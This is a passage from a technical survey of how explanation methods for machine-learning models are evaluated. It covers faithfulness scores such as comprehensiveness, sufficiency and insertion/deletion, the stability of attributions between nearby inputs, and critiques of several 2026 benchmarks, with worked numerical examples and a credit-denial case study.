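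For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, introduced two scores for a rationale R, which is a selected part of the input such as a few words of a film review:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on its words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are nearly enough to produce it. To turn an attribution into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked words. They either take as many as people marked on average for that dataset, or take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

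The correct rationale can have low comprehensiveness if another feature can produce nearly the same output. At (0.51, 0.49), u alone determines the output of max(u, v), and the rationale {u} has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.02, since v gives nearly the same output when u is removed. At (0.8, 0.2), the same rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.6. The difference comes from the model, not from a fault in the explanation at the first input.

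DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well rationales agreed with the words people had marked, but they treat this as a test of plausibility. On the film reviews, attention weights, numbers a network uses internally to combine words, agreed best with people, while LIME did better on both faithfulness scores. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* how far a model can depart from human reasoning. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it still gave the same answer 64% of the time when they deleted the questions. A person's rationale would surely mention the question, but a faithful rationale for many of those answers might not.

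### How the choice of replacement decides the winner

Removing a word is less simple than it sounds. An evaluator can delete it, swap it for another word or put a blank token in its place. Ju and colleagues tested what difference this makes, using SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and a classifier built on the language model BERT. They compared three attribution methods:

- **Leave-one-out** deletes a word and records the change in the prediction.
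- **Marg** replaces the word with likely alternatives, which BERT suggests, and averages over them.
- **HEDGE** scores a group of words by replacing all the others with blanks and checking how firmly the model still holds its prediction.

Each explanation method was scored by the average change in probability (AOPC) and the area under the probability curve (AUC), with 20% of the words altered.

| What the test does | Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
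| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes important words | AOPC, higher is better | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes important words | AUC, lower is better | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces important words | AOPC, higher is better | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces important words | AUC, lower is better | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Blanks out unimportant words | AOPC, higher is better | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
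| Blanks out unimportant words | AUC, higher is better | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each attribution method outperforms the others on the tests that most resemble its own calculation. Ju and colleagues point out that a deletion test on a single word is the same as leave-one-out, so it measures how similar an attribution method is to leave-one-out. They conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to rank methods.

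The evidence for this is strongest for leave-one-out and Marg, which swap places when only the replacement changes. HEDGE came last in all four of those tests and won only when the researchers also switched from altering important words to altering unimportant ones. That switch makes the test more like sufficiency than comprehensiveness, so a different winner is less surprising.

The conclusion is also too strong when someone has a specific question. An editor deciding which word to cut from a sentence needs to know what the model does when that word is missing, so deletion is the right test, and leave-one-out rightly ranks first on it. The table is still strong evidence against calling any of these methods the most faithful without specifying the comparison.

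### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can also create inputs unlike any in the training data. If u and v were always within 0.05 of each other in training, setting u to 0 and leaving v at 0.49 would create such an input. The model's output for it might be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs.

Petsiuk and colleagues noticed this with images. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may label them a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Medical images raise the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests explanations of a model for breast MRI scans with four kinds of masking. Its black and white masks have the values −10 and 10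 after normalisation, both outside the range of the test images. Attention masking, another of the four, avoids choosing a colour by leaving the masked patch out of the network's computation.

With tabular data, the trouble often comes from changing related features independently. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found in experiments that independent sampling produced many improbable records when features were strongly correlated. Preserving the correlations helped, but the samples still included negative values for quantities that can't be negative. The paper advises matching the samples to the question, and not presenting an explanation of the model's behaviour on impossible records as one about plausible records. It doesn't conclude that explanations based on unrealistic samples are wrong, since someone testing robustness may want strange inputs.

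In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for comparisons that resemble the training data. They draw on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that an explanation should be faithful to the meaning people will read into it. However, realistic replacements can hide a word's importance. If a review calls a film "good" and the evaluator substitutes a word that fits the context, the substitute may well be "great". The prediction will then stay the same, and "good" will look unimportant. Realistic replacements are also harder to produce because, as Sarpong and Commey note, sampling realistic values for the missing features requires an estimate of how every feature depends on the others.

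Another option is to train the model on the altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, and requires the model to have been trained on the inputs those interventions produce, so if the test masks words, the training data must include masked text. This makes the model's responses to the test more meaningful, but it only helps developers who can train the model that way. Retraining an existing model would produce a different model, and an explanation of the new one might not apply to the old.

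### Optimising explanations for the score

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) treats the insertion and deletion scores as a target to optimise. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce attributions for a fixed image classifier. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the second network ranks highest, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original prediction. Because k varies, training pushes up the whole insertion curve. Ranking pixels normally gives no useful gradient, since each pixel is either kept or replaced, so the method adds random noise to the attributions and uses a soft threshold to estimate one.

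One test compared Ra-NEM with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, scoring each method by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16.

Møller and colleagues' results partly address Ju and colleagues' worry about replacements. They repeated the test on one of the classifiers with noise, zeros and blur. The scores changed a lot, but Ra-NEM always came first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third. Ra-NEM was trained on all three replacements, so its consistent first place isn't surprising. The stable order of RISE and Integrated Gradients is better evidence, although the gap between them shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

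Doing well on a score after training for it shows that the optimisation worked, but it shows that the explanations are more faithful only to the extent that the score measures faithfulness. Møller and colleagues openly assume that it does. If the classifier responds oddly to half-erased images, the second network can learn to exploit those responses, and its attributions will then describe the classifier's reaction to erased images better than its reaction to photographs.

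A single ranking may also be unable to give the best set of features at every size, as the curves require. Suppose p is 0.6 when only feature a is present, 1 whenever b and c are both present, and 0 when only b or only c is. The best single feature is a, but the best pair is b and c, so no ranking can start with a and also have b and c as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones. They accept that this is unrealistic for many models, but argue that presenting any single attribution map already assumes it.

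### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

The scores so far differ in so many ways that a common description helps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) describes a faithfulness score as three choices: the comparison inputs, an assessment of the model's response to each, and a rule for aggregating the assessments into one number.

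| Score | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | x − I, for random changes I | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop (low is good) | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | Drop in p (high is good) | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in p (low is good) | None needed |
| Deletion | x without its top k features | p (low is good) | Mean over k |
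| Insertion | Blurred x with its top k features restored | p (high is good) | Mean over k |

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank explanations in the opposite order from the others. Their example model has four binary features and scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 individually lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale.

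| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best once. The top row matches the individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But the model scores only 1 with features 1 and 2 alone, so they are a poor rationale by sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only those two, which is why 3 and 4 have the best comprehensiveness. The model is not erratic, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

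Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because an attribution can be read as several different claims about the model, not because of measurement error or disagreement over what faithfulness is. All three scores test whether an explanation's claim is correct, but that claim could be a prediction of the effect of changing each feature, a claim that the model needs the top features, or a claim that those features are enough. On this view, evaluators should ask which claim suits the explanation's purpose.

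The framework identifies the choices, but evaluators still have to make them. It covers only scores computed by querying a fixed model on different inputs, so it leaves out tests of the model's internal computation. It can also be unclear whether a difference between scores reflects a choice of claim or a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of what replaces a removed feature could count as either, and this choice reversed the order of leave-one-out and Marg.

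### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that turns down an applicant must give notice of the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to study how far a real setting can narrow the choices. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

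The rules give some reason to use a reference profile that only just qualifies. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, set at the 75th percentile of every feature in the favourable direction.

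The rules give much less guidance on factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving the short history and heavy use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

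Ranking factors by what fixing each one alone would achieve doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then fixing only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give both zero weight. (If u and v are each 1 for a bad factor and 0 for a good one, the penalty is proportional to max(u, v), and the input here is (1, 1).) Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. They think a lender who relies on Shapley values needs to justify using shares of responsibility to choose which reasons appear.

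The choice of reference also affects how much the reasons vary from one applicant to the next. With one fixed profile, every applicant faces the same standard. The Wells Fargo researchers also consider using the nearest point at which the bank would have approved the application, which varies by applicant. Two people with similar records could then receive different reasons partly because their notices use different reference profiles.

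## Stability between nearby inputs

Two loan applicants with almost identical records would expect almost identical reasons for a refusal. Stability measures quantify how similar the explanations of nearby inputs are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for stability. An explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly the same near that input. People may also want to use the explanation as a simple stand-in for the model on nearby inputs, which they can't do if it keeps changing.

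### How to measure stability

The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, is the fastest rate at which the explanation changes between x and any input within a distance ε:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within ε of x

For most explanation methods there is no formula for this maximum, so the researchers looked for it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the ratios found so far to choose the next x′. Each trial requires a new explanation, so they allowed 200 trials per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Where features are categories, tiny changes have little meaning, so they took the maximum over real test inputs close to x.

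Max-sensitivity leaves out the division by distance:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within r of x

Yeh and colleagues estimate how much an explanation can change near x by explaining 50 random points near x and taking the largest change. They prefer this measure to the Lipschitz estimate because it stays finite as long as the attributions do. Both estimates may be too low because they can miss the worst case.

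Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation e(x) when random noise δ is added to the input x, E‖e(x) − e(x + δ)‖. An evaluator computes it by adding noise to x many times, explaining each noisy copy and averaging the changes. It measures typical changes, so a rare jump hardly affects it.

The gradient of max(u, v) changes by 1.41 between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), which are 0.028 apart, so the ratio of the change to the distance is 50. For the inputs (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t) and (0.5 − t, 0.5 + t), the ratio is 1/(2t), which grows without limit as the inputs approach the line u = v. For a constant explanation, the ratio is 0. The table gives all three measures at (0.51, 0.49), with ε and r equal to 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1.

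| Explanation | Local Lipschitz estimate | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 100 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Any constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient's Lipschitz estimate is 100 instead of 50 because the nearest points across the line are half as far away as (0.49, 0.51). At (0.8, 0.2), far from the line, the gradient's first two scores are 0 and its average sensitivity is nearly 0. A method's stability therefore depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator picks.

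All three measures also depend on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 would divide each measure by 100 without making the explanation any less erratic. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each explanation to the same length before measuring sensitivity.

### The early fragility experiments

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a network layer by layer. For tabular data, they used only LIME and SHAP, to explain random forests trained on standard datasets and a logistic regression trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-justice records. Some pairs of very similar inputs had considerably different explanations.

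They then added slight noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The classifier's confidence barely moved, but the explanations changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. Overall, methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient-based methods. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP doesn't explain this, since a shorter search tends to make a method look more stable.

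Their most striking example used a ResNet, a type of deep image classifier, and a photograph of a bull mastiff. They searched for a nearby image that maximised the Lipschitz ratio of the gradient. The image they found looked almost identical, and the probability of "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map was markedly different. The search took too much computation to repeat on more than a few photographs, so the example shows that such changes can happen but not how common they are.

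In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an attacker who can tamper with an input can change the apparent reasons for a network's decision without changing the decision. They altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the network still predicted the same class, but the saliency maps changed a lot.

These experiments don't show that any of the explanations were wrong. The gradient of max(u, v) also flips between two inputs with the same output, and it is correct at both. A ResNet contains many ReLU units, each of which can create a similar corner. The bull mastiff's two gradient maps may therefore both accurately describe how tiny changes to the input would affect the output.

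### Why explanations change

An explanation can change between nearby inputs because the method samples randomly or has a defect, or because the model itself depends on the input differently. A stability score on its own can't show which of these caused the change.

Randomness is the easiest source of variation to isolate, because an evaluator can explain the same input many times with the same model, and any variation must then come from the method. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE (which is based on counterfactuals) 50 times on each of 50 test inputs from four tabular datasets. They then measured how far down the ranking of features the order was reliable.

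The method compares the spreads of scores that two features receive over the 50 runs. The distance between these spreads is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose spreads are all at least 0.9 apart. For bell-shaped spreads of equal width, the averages must differ by at least about 2.7 standard deviations.

For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every test input in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically the same numbers every time. DiCE was often close to a baseline that assigned scores at random.

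A low k doesn't always mean that a method is bad. At (0.51, 0.49), the Shapley values of max(u, v) are 0.265 and 0.245. A sampling method with a standard deviation above about 0.0075 would fail to separate them, even if its average were correct. A high k doesn't mean that a method is good, either. Conti and colleagues point out that arbitrary constants would get a perfect score if they were all different.

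Random sampling can also inflate a Lipschitz estimate. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01. For two inputs 0.0001 apart, that noise alone gives a ratio of about 100, and the ratio keeps growing as the inputs get closer. Fixing the random seed removes the variation between runs, but every run then repeats the same sampling error. Drawing more samples reduces that error.

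Some instability comes from how a method is designed. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, describe an optional step in the tabular version of LIME that sorts each feature's values into bins. With enough samples, inputs whose values all fall in the same bins get identical explanations, but inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones. If one bin ends at an income of 50,000, applicants earning 49,999 and 50,001 may get very different explanations, even if the model's output changes smoothly with income.

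Evaluators can detect such defects by testing a method on a model whose correct explanation is known to be the same for every input. The gradient of 2u + v, for example, is (2, 1) everywhere, so any variation in a method's estimate of it comes from the method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran such a comparison on a small two-dimensional dataset. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. This suggests that much of the variation came from the network, or at least from how the methods handle a nonlinear model.

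### Smooth models and stable explanations

Khan and colleagues prove that for some methods a smooth model guarantees stable explanations. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two nearby inputs. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature present and one with it absent. Moving from x to x′ changes each output by at most L‖x − x′‖, so it changes each difference, and the average, by at most twice that. Combining all d features gives

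‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The calculation uses inputs with missing features, and the model must be equally smooth on those inputs. For max(u, v), L is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is 2.83, but the Shapley values change at a rate of at most 1.14.

Real models are rarely smooth everywhere, so Khan and colleagues use probabilities. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as the probability that the explanations for two nearby inputs are at most λ times as far apart as the inputs. If the model stays within the limit L for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs, methods that remove one feature at a time have an astuteness of at least 1 − α for λ = 2√d · L. The guarantee for SHAP is similar but can be weaker, and they prove a guarantee for RISE only when the model always stays within the limit.

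They also trained versions of the same network with strong, weak and no constraints on L. Explanations from SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing each feature) became more stable as the constraint tightened. Since the dataset and type of network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model causes some of the instability that people attribute to explanation methods.

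Khan and colleagues describe astuteness as "proportional" to the model's smoothness, but their theorems only give a lower bound. For example, a constant explanation has perfect astuteness however rough the model is. The bound can also be very loose. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the limit is 56 times L, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments leave room for a tighter one.

The theorems don't cover the gradient, which can jump even when the output changes slowly. For example, the gradient of max(u, v) jumps where u = v. The gradient's rate of change is bounded only if the model's second derivatives are bounded, and Yeh and colleagues show that such a bound also limits the gradient's max-sensitivity.

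If L holds for the model but the computed Shapley values change faster than the limit, the excess must come from sampling error or a mistake in the calculation, because the exact Shapley values can't change that fast.

### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Instability is sometimes evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. For example, the inputs (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) to the function max(u, v) are less than 0.003 apart. Lowering u by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.002 at the first input and by nothing at the second, but the gradient predicts reductions of 0.1 and 0. Because the output changes slowly, the effect of lowering u can't differ much between inputs this close, so predictions that differ by 0.1 can't both be right.

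Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. But the argument depends on the size of the change. For changes too small to cross the line u = v, the gradient predicts the effect exactly at both inputs, even though the gradient itself flips from one input to the other.

Their theorems on smoothing go further. A smoothed explanation is an average of the explanations around x, as in SmoothGrad. Its max-sensitivity is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation in that region. Its infidelity satisfies

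infidelity of smoothed e ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of e nearby

C₁ is small if the effect of altering the input varies little around x compared with the explanation's errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the explanation overestimates the effect at some nearby inputs and underestimates it at others, so that the errors cancel out. When the whole factor is below 1, smoothing lowers infidelity relative to the local average. (The paper states the condition C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the bound only makes sense if C₁ is below 1/4, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.)

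At (0.51, 0.49), smoothing with noise of 0.1 lowers the gradient's max-sensitivity from 1.41 to 0.51. It also makes the explanation better at predicting the effect of large changes but worse at predicting the effect of small ones. When the test lowers one feature by 0.1, infidelity falls from 0.0032 to 0.0016, but when the test lowers it by 0.01, infidelity rises from 0 to 0.00002.

Yeh and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On MNIST, smoothing cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They measured that infidelity by replacing the whole image with a noisy blank one, a large change that favours smoothing. When they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose, so the most stable explanations were not the most faithful.

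*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) used a method called MeTFA to stabilise existing attributions. For RISE and another image method, ScoreCAM, this made two scores slightly worse, lowering insertion and raising deletion, although an overall score stayed about the same. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) instead trained models to have stable explanations. On three faithfulness scores, those explanations did as well as or better than explanations of models trained in other ways. Yeh and colleagues also found that every method they tried had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity on a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. The explanations in these last two studies describe a different model, so the results don't show that stabilising explanations of the original model would leave them as faithful as before.

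Tan and Tian (2023) similarly argue that explanations of a robust model are already robust, but that smoothing the explanations of a less robust model can make them less faithful.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is more optimistic, arguing that robust interpretations help to uncover faithful ones, but this view partly relies on a different meaning of "robust". The paper's example is a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that switches on for masculine words could be responding to doctors or to men, and the training text is consistent with both. The robust interpretation is the one that still holds on other sentences. To pass that test, an interpretation must correctly predict the neuron's behaviour, which is much more demanding than staying the same between nearby inputs. The paper argues for this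 view but doesn't test it.

### Scores that reward raw stability

Two scores from 2026 still measure only how much the explanation changes. One is ERI-S, the version of Sengupta and colleagues' reliability index 1/(1 + Δ) in which Δ is the average change in the explanation when noise is added to the input. For max(u, v) at (0.51, 0.49), with Euclidean distance and noise of 0.1, the gradient scores 0.61, SmoothGrad 0.74 and Shapley values 0.91. Any constant explanation scores 1. The formula doesn't include how the model's output changes under the noise, which some other scores use to filter or rescale the comparison.

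Sengupta and colleagues accept this and demonstrate it on a version of the index for time series, where a constant explanation scored 1.00 and gradient times input only 0.21. When they tested how well each method's top-ranked features predicted the target, the constant explanation's features had an R² of about 0 and those from gradient times input had 0.87. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Calling it necessary seems too strong, since gradient times input was useful in their own test despite its low reliability.

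Adding a faithfulness score doesn't solve the problem if good stability can make up for poor faithfulness. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score

T(x) = αR(x) + βF(x), with α = β = 0.5 by default

The robustness score R is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attributions with and without noise, where the attributions are first rescaled to sum to 1. An explanation that is the same for every input has a divergence of 0, so its R is 1, which alone gives it half of the maximum trust score, whatever its fidelity.

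They describe the fidelity score F as high when replacing the top features with their average values noticeably shifts the prediction. Take F to be the size of that shift as a share of the output, and let the average of both u and v be 0.5. At (0.51, 0.49), the constant explanation (0, 1) names the wrong variable and has a fidelity of 0, but its trust score is 0.50. The gradient names the right variable and scores 0.29, because noise of 0.1 flips it 44% of the time. (This measures divergence in bits, so a complete flip counts as 1.)

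The printed formula for F makes this worse because it subtracts the shift from 1, which gives higher scores to explanations that pick features the model ignores. With this formula, the constant explanation scores a perfect 1.00 and the gradient 0.77.

In their audit, Ralinirina and colleagues explained models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature zero importance in an XGBoost model that was extremely confident in its predictions. To avoid dividing by zero, they added a tiny number to every attribution, which turns all-zero attributions into equal shares for all features. If the noisy copy of the input also gets zeros, the two explanations are identical and get the maximum robustness score. SHAP on XGBoost had a robustness of 0.978, the highest of any combination in the audit, and its fidelity was 0.620 whether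 they replaced 3 features or 82. Its trust score was 0.799, compared with 0.729 for SHAP on a neural network whose explanations did distinguish between features.

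## Deciding when two inputs are the same to the model

A stability score is fair only if it compares inputs that the model treats alike, because otherwise the explanations may differ for good reason. Researchers have proposed several criteria for "alike", ranging from the model assigning both inputs the same class to the inputs being related by a transformation that provably never changes the output.

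To test them, suppose a lender approves an applicant when max(u, v) is above 0.5, and its program computes the maximum as v + ReLU(u − v). The table compares the input (0.51, 0.49) with three others, each about 0.028 away.

| | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.49, 0.47) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Output | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
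| ReLU unit | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For explanations of how small changes affect the output, a good criterion would exclude the pair (0.49, 0.51), where the gradient flips, and allow the other two pairs.

### The same predicted class

The weakest criterion accepts any prediction-preserving pair, meaning two inputs to which the model gives the same predicted class:

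argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

Quantus, an open-source toolkit for scoring explanations, has an option that returns no value when a perturbation changes the prediction. An example in its documentation measures the average sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on photographs. With the option on, 8 of the 20 results displayed have no value.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), built a benchmark around this filter in April 2026. They argue that an attribution explains a specific prediction, so comparing attributions of two different predictions measures the model's sensitivity instead of the explanation's fragility. They tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on four image classifiers and about 70,000 images from three datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. They altered each image in five ways:

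- rotating it by 15 degrees
- shifting it sideways by 20 pixels
- making it 1.5 times brighter
- adding random noise
- compressing it heavily as a JPEG

For each pair that passed the filter, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar averaged three measures of agreement between the two attribution maps: structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest values. Grad-CAM scored highest on every dataset. On ImageNet it scored 0.72, compared with 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its coarseness. On the convolutional networks it produces a grid of about 7 by 7 values and stretches it over the image, which they suggest smooths away small changes.

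The benchmark also reports retention, the share of pairs that pass the filter, which is useful because a stability score based on only a few pairs may be a poor guide to the rest. But the published retention figures are inconsistent. The highest rates listed for the five alterations, over all networks and datasets, are 88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%. These average 40.8%, so no dataset's average can be higher, yet the paper lists an average of 63.3% for ImageNet.

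The 63.3% in the table is an average over the four networks. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives the rates for each network.

| Retention (%) | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG | Average of all five | Average in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20.0 | under 0.1 | 11 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet | 55.3 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 71.2 | under 0.1 | 25 | 63.3 |
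| COCO | 57.8 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 76.1 | 3.0 | 27 | 28.9 |

The ImageNet figure is the average for rotation and noise alone. Averaged over all five alterations, ImageNet's retention is about 25%, slightly below COCO's, so the paper's claim that ImageNet predictions survived best doesn't hold. The paper's overall average for rotation, 30.9%, is too low, since it matches the supplement only if ImageNet counts as zero. Including ImageNet's result raises the average to 49.3%.

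The COCO figures may also come from networks whose final layers were never trained. The researchers replaced each network's final layer with a new one that has an output for each of the 80 types of object in COCO. They describe no training for these layers and say they did no fine-tuning on individual datasets. If the new layers kept their random starting weights, the "predicted class" has nothing to do with what is in the photograph. An untrained layer might also give most photographs the same class, and retention would then be high for a trivial reason.

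The paper's abstract says that without the filter, "up to 99%" of pairs involve changed predictions, but this figure is poor evidence of how often ordinary changes to an image alter a prediction. It describes the shift, brightness and JPEG conditions, where almost no pairs passed the filter. It is hard to believe that a 20-pixel shift, 9% of the image's width, changes nearly every prediction of a trained ImageNet classifier. The paper attributes this to the black border that the shift leaves, but rotation also leaves black corners, and between 36% and 68% of ImageNet predictions stayed the same after it. A fault in how the code prepared the images would be a simpler explanation. The counts are also inconsistent, because 0.1% of 40,000 ImageNet images is 40 pairs, while the paper reports at least 553 in every condition.

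The ImageNet results for rotation and noise are the most reliable, because plenty of pairs survived and the networks kept their trained output layers. Grad-CAM still ranks first there on all four networks. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was less stable under noise than under rotation on three of the four networks. The comparison is also unfair to methods that correctly follow an object as it moves, because the benchmark does not rotate one map to match the other before comparing them. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels.

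Even with perfect data, the same-class criterion produces both false acceptances and false rejections. In the lending example, it accepts (0.49, 0.51), where the gradient flips, and rejects (0.49, 0.47), where the gradient stays the same. There is no need to reject the second pair, because an evaluator can explain the score for the same class at both inputs, whichever class the model predicts.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) uses a stricter version to test SHAP explanations of models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. A perturbation counts only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence that the traffic is an attack changes by at most 0.05. Under this rule, explanations of a random forest were the most stable overall. Explanations of XGBoost, which had the best overall predictive performance, kept a similar ranking of features, but the top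 features and the sizes of the attributions changed more. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest a similar limit on confidence but do not test its effect. In the lending example, (0.49, 0.51) would still pass a limit of 0.05 on the change in output, because the output there is exactly the same.

### A similar output score

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make the output score the main test of similarity. They use the logit F_y, the raw score for the predicted class y before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Two inputs are similar if

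|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is then the average change in the explanation over similar inputs:

OSR(x) = E‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

Lower values mean greater stability. Kiourti and colleagues want this score to reveal weaknesses in the attribution method, not the model, so they think it should not depend on how well the model was trained.

Random noise was a poor way to find similar inputs. In their example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. They instead trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images were about 1,500 copies of the image under test, so the generator learned to produce close variants of it. The training objective also included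 terms for the logit and the predicted class. Each test image needed its own generator, which took 46 seconds to train for a small CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.
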